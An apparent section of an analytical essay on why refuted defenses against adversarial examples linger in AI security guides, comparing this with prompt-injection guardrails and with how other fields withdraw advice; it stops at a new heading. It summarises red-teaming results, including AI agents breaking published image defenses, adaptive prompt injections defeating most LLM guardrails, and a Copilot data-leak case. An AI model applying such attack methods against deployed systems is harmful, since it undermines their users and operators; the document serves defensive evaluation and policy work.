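If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, a defense that stops every attack can lower accuracy by at most 0.95 percentage points, to 94.05%, before it causes more errors than it prevents. A broken defense stops fewer attacks, so its limit is lower. If it stops half of them, the limit is about 0.48 points.

The result changes a lot if successful attacks cost more than ordinary errors. In an example from Raff and colleagues, a bank can often recover money from an ordinary borrower it should have turned down, but not from a criminal who has moved the money abroad. If each successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, a defense that stops every attack is worth using even if it lowers accuracy by up to 8.7 points.

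Detectors have a similar drawback because they raise false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 85% of attacks and wrongly rejects 5% of ordinary images, roughly in line with the designers' tests of feature squeezing. If 100 of 10,000 images are attacks, it stops 85 attacks and rejects 495 ordinary images, almost six false alarms for every attack stopped.

Adding layers increases false rejections. Two filters that each reject 5% of ordinary inputs, independently of each other, together reject 9.75%. Carlini and Wagner tested a detector made of a series of classifiers, which rejected an image if any of them flagged it. On MNIST, the first classifier caught 62% of adversarial examples and wrongly rejected 37% of natural images. The whole series wrongly rejected 92% of natural images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10, so it was useless even against an attacker who didn't know about it.

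Defenses differ in how much computation they add. Feature squeezing with two squeezers runs the classifier three times for each image. Distillation adds no computation once the network is in use and barely changes accuracy. Its main drawback is probably false confidence, the danger named in the title of Athalye and colleagues' paper "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security." A team that counts distillation as protection may not look for anything better.

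Better measures are often available, and many don't involve changing the model. Raff and colleagues suggest requiring users to register with a credit card, retraining the model every few months so that old attacks stop working, and having people check a random sample of its predictions. These checks also help a company estimate how often attacks occur, which it needs for the calculation above. Raff and colleagues think most companies can manage without robust models, but they regard robust training as one of the few workable options for products such as antivirus software, which attackers can install and take apart.

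Nobody seems to have measured how often a broken defense displaces measures like these. The risk is plausible, but its size is unknown.

### Whether attacks still cost much

The claim that a weak layer raises attackers' costs is hard to check because researchers rarely measure those costs. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defenses from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's work. A practitioner quoted on Apruzzese and colleagues' poster thought that computing an adversarial example was cheap compared with building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving a recognizable mark.

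AI systems can now do some of that engineering. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could break published image defenses on their own. It includes 51 implementations from real research code and 24 simplified versions written for teaching. An attack succeeds if it cuts the model's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

| AI system | Real research code broken | Teaching versions broken |
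|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Best combination of agents | 37% | 87% |

In the March 2025 version of the paper, Carlini and colleagues put the cost of trying to break a defense at $0.51 to $3.74. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the cheapest, and its success rate implies a cost of roughly $4 for each real defense broken.

These figures don't directly measure how well attacks on companies would work. The agents had the defense's code, which outsiders usually lack, and some of the defenses already had published attacks that the models might have seen in training. On the other hand, some of the agents' failures had little to do with the strength of the defense. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an obsolete version of the TensorFlow library, largely because the models kept making mistakes with the old software.

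Nobody appears to have published results on this benchmark for models released in 2026. Newer models are much better at programming, so their success rates are probably higher. In related work, *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents devised attacks that make language models break their rules or follow planted instructions, and that these attacks did better than all of the 30-plus existing methods tested. *Claudini* argues that any new defense should at least withstand attacks of this kind.

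Attackers who succeed with decades-old tricks have no reason to use such agents yet. But if a broken defense blocks those tricks, moving beyond them now takes less effort than it did when Apruzzese and colleagues studied the problem. The argument for keeping a broken defense because it makes attacks harder is getting weaker, though it still applies where attackers can't see the model and can make only a few attempts.

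### When a guide can reasonably list a broken defense

A guide can justify listing a broken defense if the entry names the attackers the defense is meant for, gives evidence that it stops methods those attackers use, and reports, with a citation, the result against an attacker who knows about the defense.

Other conditions depend on the organization, so the guide can only tell readers to check them. The defense should stop attacks that the other layers miss, and those attacks should do more harm than the defense does through lost accuracy, false alarms and added computing time. Nobody should count it as protection against an informed attacker or use it in place of a stronger measure.

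Defensive distillation doesn't qualify. There is no good evidence that it stops the simple methods real attackers seem to use, and published attacks defeat it without modification. If a guide mentions it at all, an honest entry would be:

> **Defensive distillation is not recommended.** It stops some early gradient-based attacks, but Carlini and Wagner (2016) fooled distilled networks on every image they tried with small changes. Adversarial training or a certified method is recommended for robustness instead.

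Input transformations have a better case, because a particular filter might stop a particular simple attack. Their entry could say:

Input transformations can serve as an optional extra filter because they may stop attackers who don't know about them. Defenders should not rely on them against informed attackers, because Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) reduced the accuracy of several to 0%. Before using one, defenders should measure its effect on ordinary inputs and test the whole system with attacks designed to beat every layer at once.

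## Whether guardrails for language models repeat the pattern

In a prompt injection attack, text that a language model reads, such as an email or web page, makes the model act in a way its developer did not intend. A guardrail is a control around the model that checks its inputs, outputs or actions and blocks those that look unsafe.

Image defenses passed weak tests, failed under adaptive attacks and stayed in industry guidance. Much of this has now happened again with language model defenses. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defenses with attacks adapted to each one and defeated most of them.

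Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, blame the way designers test their defenses. Many designers reuse a fixed collection of prompts that once worked on older models, or run general attack software that they haven't adapted to the defense. Nasr and colleagues call this "strictly worse" than the state of testing a decade earlier. That overstates how good earlier testing was, since adaptive tests were rare then too. But good tests are harder to run now. A program that follows gradients can break most image defenses, whereas skilled people still find weaknesses in language models that automated attacks miss. A convincing test is therefore expensive, because it needs human attackers.

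The two fields overlap in other ways. Schulhoff's *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* treats resistance to prompt injection as a form of the robustness that researchers once studied with altered stop signs. Schulhoff also worked on the twelve-defense study. Some of the new defenses adapt old ones. The NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues lists a method, based on randomized smoothing, that randomly alters a prompt several times and combines the model's answers. It also lists methods that paraphrase a prompt before the model reads it, much as JPEG compression alters an image before classification.

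### What the guides say

Separately from the AI Exchange, another OWASP project publishes the *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a ranked list of risks in software that uses large language models (LLMs). OWASP (2026) released the current edition in early August and again ranked prompt injection first. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP advises developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model may do and where its outputs can go. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes the project's leaders as saying, "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." OWASP still includes guardrails among its mitigations, as Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes, but it doesn't expect them to be enough.

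The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had taken a similar position on December 8, 2025, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a blog post by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research. SQL injection is an old flaw in which a database treats text from a website visitor as a command. Developers can prevent it with parameterized queries, which keep commands and data separate. A language model has no such separation. It receives the developer's instructions and the untrusted text as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. David C concludes that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be.

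The NCSC post therefore focuses on limiting the damage. For example, a model that reads emails from strangers should have no more privileges than those strangers would. The post also warns against filters that block known bad phrases, because attackers can reword a request in endless ways. It tells buyers to be wary of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

One of the NCSC's suggestions does resemble the older pattern. The post recommends marking untrusted text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions, and cites Microsoft research. It also links to the twelve-defense study but doesn't mention that the study tested Microsoft's marking method. Still, David C presents marking only as a way to make attacks harder, which is far more cautious than ENISA's entry on defensive distillation.

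NIST's warning came earlier, in March 2025. Vassilev and colleagues list detectors that use language models to spot harmful inputs or outputs, and add in the same paragraph that attackers can fool these detectors too. A detector may also fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors, in which case it adds little protection. Vassilev and colleagues write that current mitigations "do not offer full protection against all attacker techniques". They also suggest using several models with different permissions, so that a model exposed to untrusted text can't do much harm.

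Vassilev and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of showing an unwanted behavior, some prompt will trigger it. That prompt may be hard to find, however, and they still consider testing worthwhile because it can make attacks require more effort than many attackers are willing or able to make.

MITRE is less direct in its ATLAS entry on guardrails, AML.M0020, which it created in March 2025 and last revised on July 31, 2026. The entry describes eight kinds of guardrail, from screening prompts to checking the actions a model proposes. MITRE tells readers to keep testing guardrails and to update them "as adversarial techniques evolve". This is good advice, but MITRE doesn't mention that adaptive attacks have beaten most of the published defenses researchers tested. Three of the entry's four references are pages from technology companies (Datadog, Microsoft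 and Nvidia), and the fourth is OWASP's list. MITRE also suggests blocklists without the NCSC's caution, although a list of forbidden actions is much sounder than a list of forbidden phrases.

Neither these organizations nor the laboratory researchers on the twelve-defense study consider the problem solved. The researchers argue that designers need much stronger tests before they can convincingly claim robustness. Their paper is research, though, not an official statement by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google about their products.

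### What vendors claim

Companies that sell protection are less consistent. In August 2024 the security company Zenity tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, and managed to manipulate it. According to the case study in MITRE's ATLAS, Microsoft responded that its security division "provides a robust suite of protection that customers can use". No known method reliably stops this kind of attack, so "robust" is a strong word, though Microsoft also said it was still improving its systems and did not claim to have eliminated the problem.

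The headings on some undated pages overstate what the explanations support. Cloudflare's *How to prevent prompt injection* describes the possible attacks as "nearly endless", then discusses prompt validation and guardrails. Palo Alto Networks' *Explore the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs* recommends "prompt-based attack prevention" among other capabilities and describes its guide as aligned with OWASP's latest guidance. OWASP does not promise prevention in either of the two most recent editions of its list. It wrote in the 2025 edition that it was "unclear if there are fool-proof methods of prevention", and in the 2026 edition it tells developers to plan for failure.

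Vendors also use the list to introduce their own products. In *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, published on the website of the internet company Akamai, Meiri (2026) wrote that early detection of attackers' probing was "critical to stopping multistage attacks". The next item on the page introduces Akamai's Firewall for AI. The NCSC also recommends watching for early signs of an attack, so the advice is reasonable, but it supports monitoring in general rather than a particular firewall.

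The security company Mend.io repeats OWASP's warning more faithfully. Its *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* states that "the model will be fooled" and advises customers to limit the consequences. It also advertises tools for hardening a model's instructions and protecting the model in use. It argues that a vendor shouldn't use one model to check another from the same family, because the two would share blind spots. NIST's point about detectors that fail together with the model supports this argument, which also favors independent companies such as Mend.io.

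Mindgard's undated page on model hardening listed broken image defenses without any warning, but Mend.io and Invicti copied OWASP's warning along with its ranking. Omitting warnings was part of the old pattern, and that has changed on at least some vendors' pages.

### How long the warnings took

The table compares the date of the evidence against a defense with the dates of the guides that discuss it. For language models, that evidence is the October 2025 study of twelve defenses.

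| Defense | Evidence of failure | Guide | Date of guide | Warning in the entry | Time after the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | July 2016 | ENISA | December 2021 | None | 5 years 5 months |
| Defensive distillation | July 2016 | OWASP AI Exchange | May 2024 | "Security concerns have arisen" | 7 years 10 months |
| Defensive distillation | July 2016 | MITRE | July 2026 | None | 10 years |
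| Input transformations | 2018 | OWASP AI Exchange | May 2024 | Names attacks that defeat them | About 6 years |
| Input transformations | 2018 | MITRE | July 2026 | Test against adaptive attackers | About 8 years |
| Language model defenses | October 2025 | OWASP Top 10, 2025 edition | November 2024 | Foolproof prevention may not exist | 11 months before |
| Language model defenses | October 2025 | NIST | March 2025 | No full protection | 7 months before |
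| Language model defenses | October 2025 | NCSC | December 2025 | May never be totally mitigated | 2 months |
| Language model defenses | October 2025 | MITRE | July 2026 | Keep testing and updating | 9 months |
| Language model defenses | October 2025 | OWASP Top 10, 2026 edition | August 2026 | Expect the model to be fooled | 10 months |

Judging by these dates, warnings now reach guidance much sooner. OWASP and NIST had published theirs before the study came out, and the NCSC linked to the study within about two months. The warnings also spread quickly. A day after the NCSC's post, the security company Malwarebytes relayed the warning to its readers in *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). OWASP (2026) counted more than 10,000 downloads of its new list in the first 48 hours.

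The comparison depends partly on the starting date. NIST was already citing evidence that models remained highly vulnerable before the twelve-defense study appeared. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and OWASP (2024) released its 2025 edition on November 18, 2024, so the warning came two years or a little more after the term appeared. That is still much less than the gap for defensive distillation, although the OWASP AI Exchange may have added its warning about distillation some time before May 2024.

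Most of the new warnings are general ones that no method is fully reliable, and they don't identify the defenses that failed. ENISA's general warning in 2021 had the same weakness. NIST is more specific in places. For example, it cites attacks on detectors and on "unlearning", which is meant to remove harmful knowledge from a model after training. General warnings probably do less harm for language models than they did for image classifiers, because no defense against prompt injection yet seems to have as good a record as adversarial training.

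Warnings about the older defenses still lag behind those about guardrails. MITRE revised its entry recommending defensive distillation on July 31, 2026, the same day it last revised its guardrails entry. OWASP's AI Exchange still recommended gradient masking in 2026, while OWASP's other project told developers to expect their models to be fooled. The difference in warnings therefore seems to depend more on the subject than on the organization.

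Guidance on prompt injection probably changed faster because the failures are easier to see. Many people use products built on language models and can see them fail, whereas masked gradients are invisible to users. A failure in a named product also puts pressure on the company that sells it, as the Cylance bypass did in 2019. But nobody appears to have studied the difference in speed, so this explanation is only an inference.

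### The vendors' reply

Vendors can reply that defensive distillation is a fixed method, whereas they update guardrails as new attacks appear and combine them with limits on what the model can access. They can therefore argue that a study of published defenses doesn't settle how well a maintained product works. IBM's *How to prevent prompt injection attacks* similarly recommends updates and patches to help applications "stay ahead of hackers", along with several layers of controls that make up for one another's weaknesses.

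The evidence for updates is limited. IBM points out that GPT-4 is less susceptible to prompt injection than GPT-3.5, but a comparison of two old OpenAI models is weak evidence of what happens when a vendor updates a guardrail. MITRE describes a more relevant case, in which Zenity got a test agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio to release private data. Microsoft quickly fixed the problem and Zenity's prompts stopped working, but MITRE adds that "other prompts may still be effective".

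Quick fixes like this are an advantage of hosted services, because the provider can update a guardrail for every customer at once. That is much easier than replacing a distilled network. Updates should also stop attackers who only reuse known prompts. But a vendor that keeps adjusting a guardrail until it blocks the known prompts may only be fitting it to those prompts, as designers of image defenses did with known attacks.

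Educated Guesswork's *AI security policy* calls guardrails "modestly effective for hosted models" in a continuing arms race. That judgment concerns people who misuse a model themselves, so it applies only indirectly to prompt injection.

For its 2026 top ten list, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Practitioners' votes counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. Prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. On August 5, 2026, Invicti interpreted this as good news, writing that "low incident counts mean the defenses are working", though it added that the work wasn't finished.

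A low count could also mean that few people notice or report successful attacks. Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts. The database gains 50 incidents if guardrails stop 99% of the attempts and victims report half of the successful ones, but it also gains 50 if guardrails stop only 50% and victims report 1% of the successful ones. The count alone therefore can't distinguish a good guardrail from a poor one. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP also credits defenders' efforts for the low number but concludes that the public count understates the risk.

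The case for access limits is stronger, though it rests mainly on logic rather than measurements. If a model can't send email, no text it reads can make it leak data by email, whether or not a guardrail recognizes the attack. "Excessive agency", which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs, rose from sixth to third place in OWASP's 2026 list, and Invicti reports that the votes and the incident data agreed on this. The data suggest that broad permissions lead to harm, but they don't measure how much harm tighter limits would prevent.

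Limits also make a product less useful. An assistant that answers customers' emails has to read messages from strangers and send replies, so its developer can't remove either ability. Requiring a person to approve each reply would reduce the risk, but the assistant would then save much less time. David C writes that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

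## Ways to get warnings into guidance sooner

To correct advice like MITRE's on defensive distillation, someone has to tell the guide's maintainers about the research result, and then tell everyone who copied from the guide. Cryptographers, password experts and doctors have all had to withdraw widely followed advice, and their experience suggests what a correction needs.

### How other fields withdraw advice

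#### The SHA-1 hash function

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string that serves as its fingerprint. SHA-1, part of a US federal standard since 1995, produces strings of 160 bits. A digital signature usually covers the hash instead of the whole file, so an attacker who finds a collision, meaning two files with the same hash, can get one file signed and swap in the other.

Finding a SHA-1 collision by brute force takes about 2⁸⁰ attempts. In February 2005, Xiaoyun Wang and two colleagues announced a method that needed about 2⁶⁹, roughly 2,000 times fewer but still too many for anyone to carry out at the time.

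NIST (2022) keeps its old policy statements on SHA-1 on the same page as the new ones, so readers can easily follow the withdrawal. The table adds dates from Vumetric's *NIST says you better dump weak SHA-1 ... by 2030* (2022) and SecurityWeek.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2005 | Researchers announce a theoretical attack |
| March 2006 | NIST tells federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures as soon as practical, and by the end of 2010 at the latest |
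| 2011 | NIST deprecates SHA-1 |
| 2013 | NIST disallows it for signatures, with limited exceptions |
| January 2017 | Certificate authorities, which vouch for websites' identities, stop issuing SHA-1 certificates |
| February 2017 | Researchers produce the first collision |
| December 2022 | NIST announces a final retirement date |
| December 31, 2030 | Last day before NIST moves products that still offer SHA-1 as an approved algorithm to its historical list |

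NIST warned agencies 13 months after the attack, before anyone had produced a collision. The evidence against defensive distillation was much stronger from the start, because Carlini and Wagner's attacks worked in practice.

Removing SHA-1 has taken far longer than warning about it. The 2010 deadline slipped by about three years, and almost 26 years will have passed between the attack and the final retirement date. NIST also restricted SHA-1 one use at a time. In 2015 it still allowed agencies to verify old signatures with SHA-1 and to use it in some functions that don't depend on collision resistance.

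NIST had several advantages in retiring SHA-1 that nobody has for machine learning defenses. It published the standard that contained SHA-1, so withdrawing the algorithm was clearly its responsibility. It also validates cryptographic products and can influence what the government buys. After 2030 the federal government may not purchase modules that still use SHA-1, according to a NIST scientist quoted in Vumetric's *NIST Retires SHA-1 Cryptographic Algorithm* (2022). A replacement, SHA-2, was already available. And a web browser can check which hash function a certificate uses and reject SHA-1, whereas a customer usually can't tell how a vendor trained a model.

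#### Forced password changes

For years, many organizations made staff choose new passwords every 60 or 90 days. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter at the University of North Carolina tested whether this helped in 2010, using passwords from more than 7,700 old university accounts. When they knew a user's previous password, they could guess the next one within five tries for 17% of accounts. With a few seconds of computing on a stolen password file, they could work out 41% of the next passwords. Many people had just changed a digit or a symbol.

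In June 2017, seven years after the study, NIST changed its *Digital Identity Guidelines* to say that organizations "should not" require periodic password changes. The 2025 edition, about fifteen years after the study, strengthened this to "shall not", with an exception when there is evidence that someone has stolen the password.

Other rule-makers were slower. The 2022 version of the payment card industry's security standard still listed changing passwords every 90 days as one way to comply for accounts protected only by a password. An organization could therefore comply with one respected standard through a practice that went against another.

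The wording "shall not" counters the checklist effect because an employee who drops a familiar control can show an auditor the rule against it. If NIST had only deleted the old advice, the employee would have had nothing to show. For the same reason, MITRE should mark defensive distillation as refuted instead of just deleting it. Companies that have already copied the recommendation also wouldn't learn from a deletion that the defense had been refuted.

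#### Abandoned medical practices

Doctors use the term "medical reversal" for the discovery that an established treatment doesn't work. For *A Decade of Reversal* (2013), Prasad and colleagues read ten years of original articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found 363 that tested an existing practice. Of these, 146 (40%) contradicted the practice, 138 (38%) supported it, and the rest were inconclusive. The 40% doesn't apply to medicine as a whole, because researchers tend to test practices they already doubt and journal editors favor surprising results. But the review gave guideline writers a list of practices to reconsider.

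Researchers have started to list published defenses that later analysis showed to be ineffective, and Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty in *AutoAdvExBench*. Nobody seems to have made a comparable list of the defenses named in AI security guides.

Medicine also has a common system for grading evidence, called GRADE, which an international working group began developing in 2000. Reviewers use it to rate their confidence in a treatment's effect as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for problems such as inconsistent results or indirectness, meaning that the evidence comes from patients or conditions other than those the guideline covers. They separately decide whether to recommend for or against the treatment, and how strongly.

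The original evidence for defensive distillation was indirect. Papernot and colleagues tested the defense against an attack that didn't take it into account, whereas a guide's readers may face attackers who do. A reviewer using something like GRADE would have had to lower the evidence's rating for indirectness, even before anyone broke the defense.

GRADE would need one major change for use in security. It should rate a defense by the best attack within the threat model, however many weaker attacks failed. GRADE estimates average effects, which works in medicine because diseases don't adapt to a guideline within weeks, as attackers can. A defense that one adaptive attack beats every time is not secure, even if it passed a hundred other tests.

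These systems also need funding. The US government's National Guideline Clearinghouse listed medical guidelines only if their publishers had reviewed them within the past five years. It closed in July 2018 when its funding ended.

The precedents suggest that a correction needs an owner, a status label and a deadline. NIST was responsible for the advice on SHA-1 and passwords, used terms such as "deprecated" and "disallowed" that readers could act on, and gave SHA-1 an end date. The ATLAS entry on model hardening has an owner, MITRE, but no status label or deadline for checking the evidence.

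### Vulnerability records

Security teams already follow databases of known software flaws, so a warning there might reach people who never read research papers.

On March 19, 2020, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) published note VU#425163 on neural networks trained by gradient descent. Spring and three co-authors described "a vulnerability in the algorithm" that lets attackers make a classifier give wrong answers. They named adversarial training as the only well-tested defense and warned that preprocessing the data or obfuscating the gradients doesn't work against an attacker who knows about it.

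That warning was short, clear and free to read, and it came out 21 months before ENISA recommended both kinds of defense. Its limited effect may be partly due to its form. The title and opening are about classifiers in general, so someone looking up defensive distillation or JPEG compression would probably not find it. CERT/CC notified no vendors because the note described no particular product. The severity score is 0, apparently because nobody filled in the fields used to calculate it, so software that sorts notes by severity would put this one last.

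Spring and his co-authors also overstated the problem when they wrote that attackers can always fool such networks, because certified methods rule out errors from small enough changes to the images they certify. And their note sends readers to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox for reference versions of attacks and defenses, including defensive distillation.

#### A number for a product

The best-known identifiers come from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program, which gives each publicly known flaw a number. At least one, CVE-2019-20634, covers an evasion attack on the email filter sold by the security company Proofpoint. According to MITRE's ATLAS case study, researchers at Silent Break Security built a copy of the filter's model, studied which words gave an email a better score, and used the results to get malicious emails past the real filter.

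This fits the CVE system because there is a named product and a company that can fix it. But the CVE number doesn't identify other filters with the same weakness, or show whether a defense the vendor adds afterward will work.

#### A number for a method

It is less clear whether a broken defense can have a CVE number, because a defense is a method. SHA-1 provides a precedent. CIRCL's *CVE-2005-4900 (GCVE-0-2005-4900)* (2016) dates the flaw's disclosure to February 15, 2005, and the record to October 14, 2016. By then NIST had been warning about SHA-1 for a decade, so the number did not speed up the first warning.

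The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2005-4900 Detail* includes an unusual disclaimer that the number exists to give people a common way to refer to the problem, and that this "is not, by itself, a technology recommendation". It also notes that SHA-1 is probably present in a large number of products across the industry. This breadth is the main objection to giving CVE numbers to methods. Security teams use these records to find out which of their products need a patch, and they can't do that with a record that covers an unknown share of all software.

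People also disagree about what counts as a vulnerability. CERT/CC defines one as a set of conditions or behaviors that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. If a company never claimed that its photo classifier could resist attackers, it is debatable whether an adversarial example violates any policy. The case is easier for a company that relies on defensive distillation for protection, because it has a policy that the defense doesn't enforce.

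Broken defenses might fit better in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of types of mistakes that MITRE also runs. CIRCL files the SHA-1 record under CWE-327, "Use of a Broken or Risky Cryptographic Algorithm". CWE already has an entry, CWE-1039, for recognition systems that handle adversarial inputs badly. MITRE could add another for the use of a broken robustness technique, with defensive distillation as its first example.

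Code scanners could flag calls to refuted defenses. Many already flag calls to SHA-1, and a call to the distillation defense in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is just as easy to recognize. Developers would see the warning when they add the defense, without having to read a guide. Researchers should be able to turn the alert off. A scanner would still miss a version that a company wrote itself.

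### Checklists and standard attacks

Another way to improve guidance is to stop weak defenses from looking strong in the first place.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues, explains how researchers should test a defense and what reviewers should look for. Its nine authors include Nicolas Papernot, one of the inventors of defensive distillation. They keep the source text in a public repository, invite others to improve it, and treat the author list as open to change. This makes the checklist much easier to correct than an ordinary paper.

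The checklist also corrects a misuse of earlier work. Carlini and Wagner's study of ten detectors included an attacker who doesn't know about the defense, but only to show that some detectors failed even then. In the checklist, they regret not saying so explicitly and ask researchers not to cite the study to justify testing against that attacker alone. Someone who reads only the detector study won't see this request.

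Adaptive tests were common by 2020, but a study that year found that all thirteen defenses it examined were weaker than claimed. Even if a checklist gets designers to run these tests, it can't ensure that they run them well.

#### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020) designed AutoAttack to require less of that skill. It combines two gradient attacks that adjust their own step size, a third attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and a fourth that uses random search instead of gradients. Random search should not beat the other attacks on a network with useful gradients, so if it does, the gradients may be masked.

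One of the gradient attacks uses a loss that defensive distillation can't switch off:

loss = −(correct class's logit − highest other logit) ÷ (highest logit − third-highest logit)

If the logits are 9, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct, the loss is −(9 − 3) ÷ (9 − 1) = −0.75. If distillation makes all logits 100 times larger, the loss is −(900 − 300) ÷ (900 − 100), which is also −0.75. This loss depends only on the proportions between the logits, so it avoids the rounding problem that makes the usual loss fail. A developer who does not know about distillation's flaw would probably discover it by running AutoAttack.

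Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from recent papers. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the designers had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points.

AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, so a defense can pass it and then fail an adaptive attack, as *MeanSparse* did. AutoAttack works best as a minimum requirement. A guide that recommended only defenses with a published AutoAttack result would exclude many of the worst ones with little extra work.

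Researchers are building similar tools for language models. *AutoDojo* (2026) adapts prompt injections to the defense under test. Five of the ten defenses tested almost completely stopped a fixed attack on an agent built with GPT-4o-mini, but the adapted attack got through four of those five. Defenses that limit what the whole system can do generally held up better, which supports the NCSC's advice.

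#### RobustBench

RobustBench lists AutoAttack results in a public table and lowers a model's score when someone finds a better attack. This is close to what guidance needs, because a refutation changes the number next to the model's name.

But most of the defenses in the guides aren't in the table. RobustBench normally accepts only models that have usable gradients, give the same output every time and don't run an optimization loop before classifying. These conditions exclude the three kinds of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues described. That is sensible for a leaderboard, since a standard attack would give misleading scores for such models. However, a guide editor who looks up random resizing or Defense-GAN finds nothing, and may think that nobody has tested them. A separate list of refuted defenses, with the best attack on each, would fill that gap.

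### Connecting papers to their refutations

Journals can attach a correction to an article, but machine learning researchers publish mostly at conferences. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the largest conferences have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper, no way to attach a correction to it, and no power to force anyone to withdraw it. *Visible, Trackable, Forkable* (2026) adds that even when a journal publishes a correction, people who later cite the article may not notice it. It proposes software as a model, because fixing bugs there is routine and every version records what changed.

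Refutations can be hard to find. Doc2Vec, a method for turning documents into lists of numbers, has nearly 14,000 citations. One of its two inventors has publicly said that the other's results were not reproducible, but Schaeffer and colleagues note that a reader has to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet. They also mention that a published critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples has only 2% as many citations as the paper itself.

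They propose that conferences create a track for "refutations and critiques", with its own reviewing standards and a link from each accepted critique to the paper it criticizes. A submission would have to address an important claim, support its case with evidence that reviewers can check, and avoid personal attacks. The criticized researchers could respond. Li (2025), in *A Case for a "Refutations and Critiques" Track in Statistics Journals*, makes a similar proposal for statistics after finding serious errors in the proofs of two published papers.

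#### Objections to a refutations track

One objection is that important refutations already get published. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that reviewers are often indifferent to them and sometimes have ties to the work under attack. Refutations of adversarial defenses do get published, but Carlini and colleagues explain in *AutoAdvExBench* that researchers don't usually regard breaking a single defense as a contribution, so attack papers tend to break eight, ten or thirteen at once. The refutation of one defense may therefore be delayed until someone has collected enough others to attack with it.

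The most important refutations did not have this trouble. Carlini and Wagner's second paper on distillation won an award in 2017 at the same security conference that had published the defense a year earlier, and the paper by Athalye and colleagues won an award at a leading conference. ENISA listed Carlini and Wagner's paper in its bibliography. More prestige would not have helped much in these cases, but a visible link from the defense paper to the attack might have, because ENISA's compilers could have seen it when they looked up the defense.

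A second objection is that the track would encourage hostile or trivial papers. Schaeffer and colleagues take this seriously and rely on the reviewing standards to prevent such papers.

Refutations can also be wrong. *Position* gives the example of a 2024 defense called "Ensemble Everything Everywhere". Researchers reported that it was not robust, then found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims. A guide that changed its entry the day the refutation appeared would have had to change it again. This is a good reason to wait for the designers' response, but a response usually takes weeks or months, so it doesn't justify a delay of ten years.

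#### What conferences have adopted

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, is including the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge as an official track for the first time at its December 2026 meeting in Sydney. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* describes failed and successful reproductions as equally valuable.

NeurIPS's reproducibility track would do little about the older defenses, from 2015 to 2018, because its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* covers only claims published since 2025. Papers must also first pass review at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and they don't become part of the NeurIPS proceedings.

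Checking reproducibility would also miss many broken defenses. The original results on defensive distillation are probably reproducible, but the conclusion about security is wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues chose the words "refutations and critiques" for this reason, and cite two papers by Carlini, Wagner and colleagues among their examples. The NeurIPS track welcomes studies that test whether a claim holds in new settings, though, and an adaptive attack might qualify.

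#### The untested majority

Most defenses have neither a refutation nor an independent confirmation. To build their benchmark, Carlini and colleagues searched more than 600,000 papers and found 1,652 that might propose defenses against adversarial examples. After checking by hand, they kept 211 that were clearly defenses, had public code and differed enough from each other. They got the code to run for only 46. The failures were mostly due to outdated libraries and missing instructions, and they stress that failing to run the code doesn't mean the other papers are wrong.

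AI agents could work through such a backlog, as they can already break some defenses without help. A larger experiment in 2026 suggests that they could do this quickly, but that people would have to check the results carefully. Over 19 days, 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers from that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. Abid's summary, *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, reports that agents falsified or contested at least one claim in 23% of the papers. For 242 papers, however, independent teams got conflicting results.

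A participant on Hugging Face, the platform that co-organized the event, counted 405 claims marked both "verified" and "falsified". In one case, an agent tested the exact boundary value named in a mathematical claim and found that the claim failed there, while another agent had tried only four smaller values. Weak attacks on defenses mislead in the same way because they test only the easy cases. An agent's successful attack is much easier to trust than its failure to find one, since anyone can run the adversarial examples through the model and count the errors.

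### Changing the catalogues

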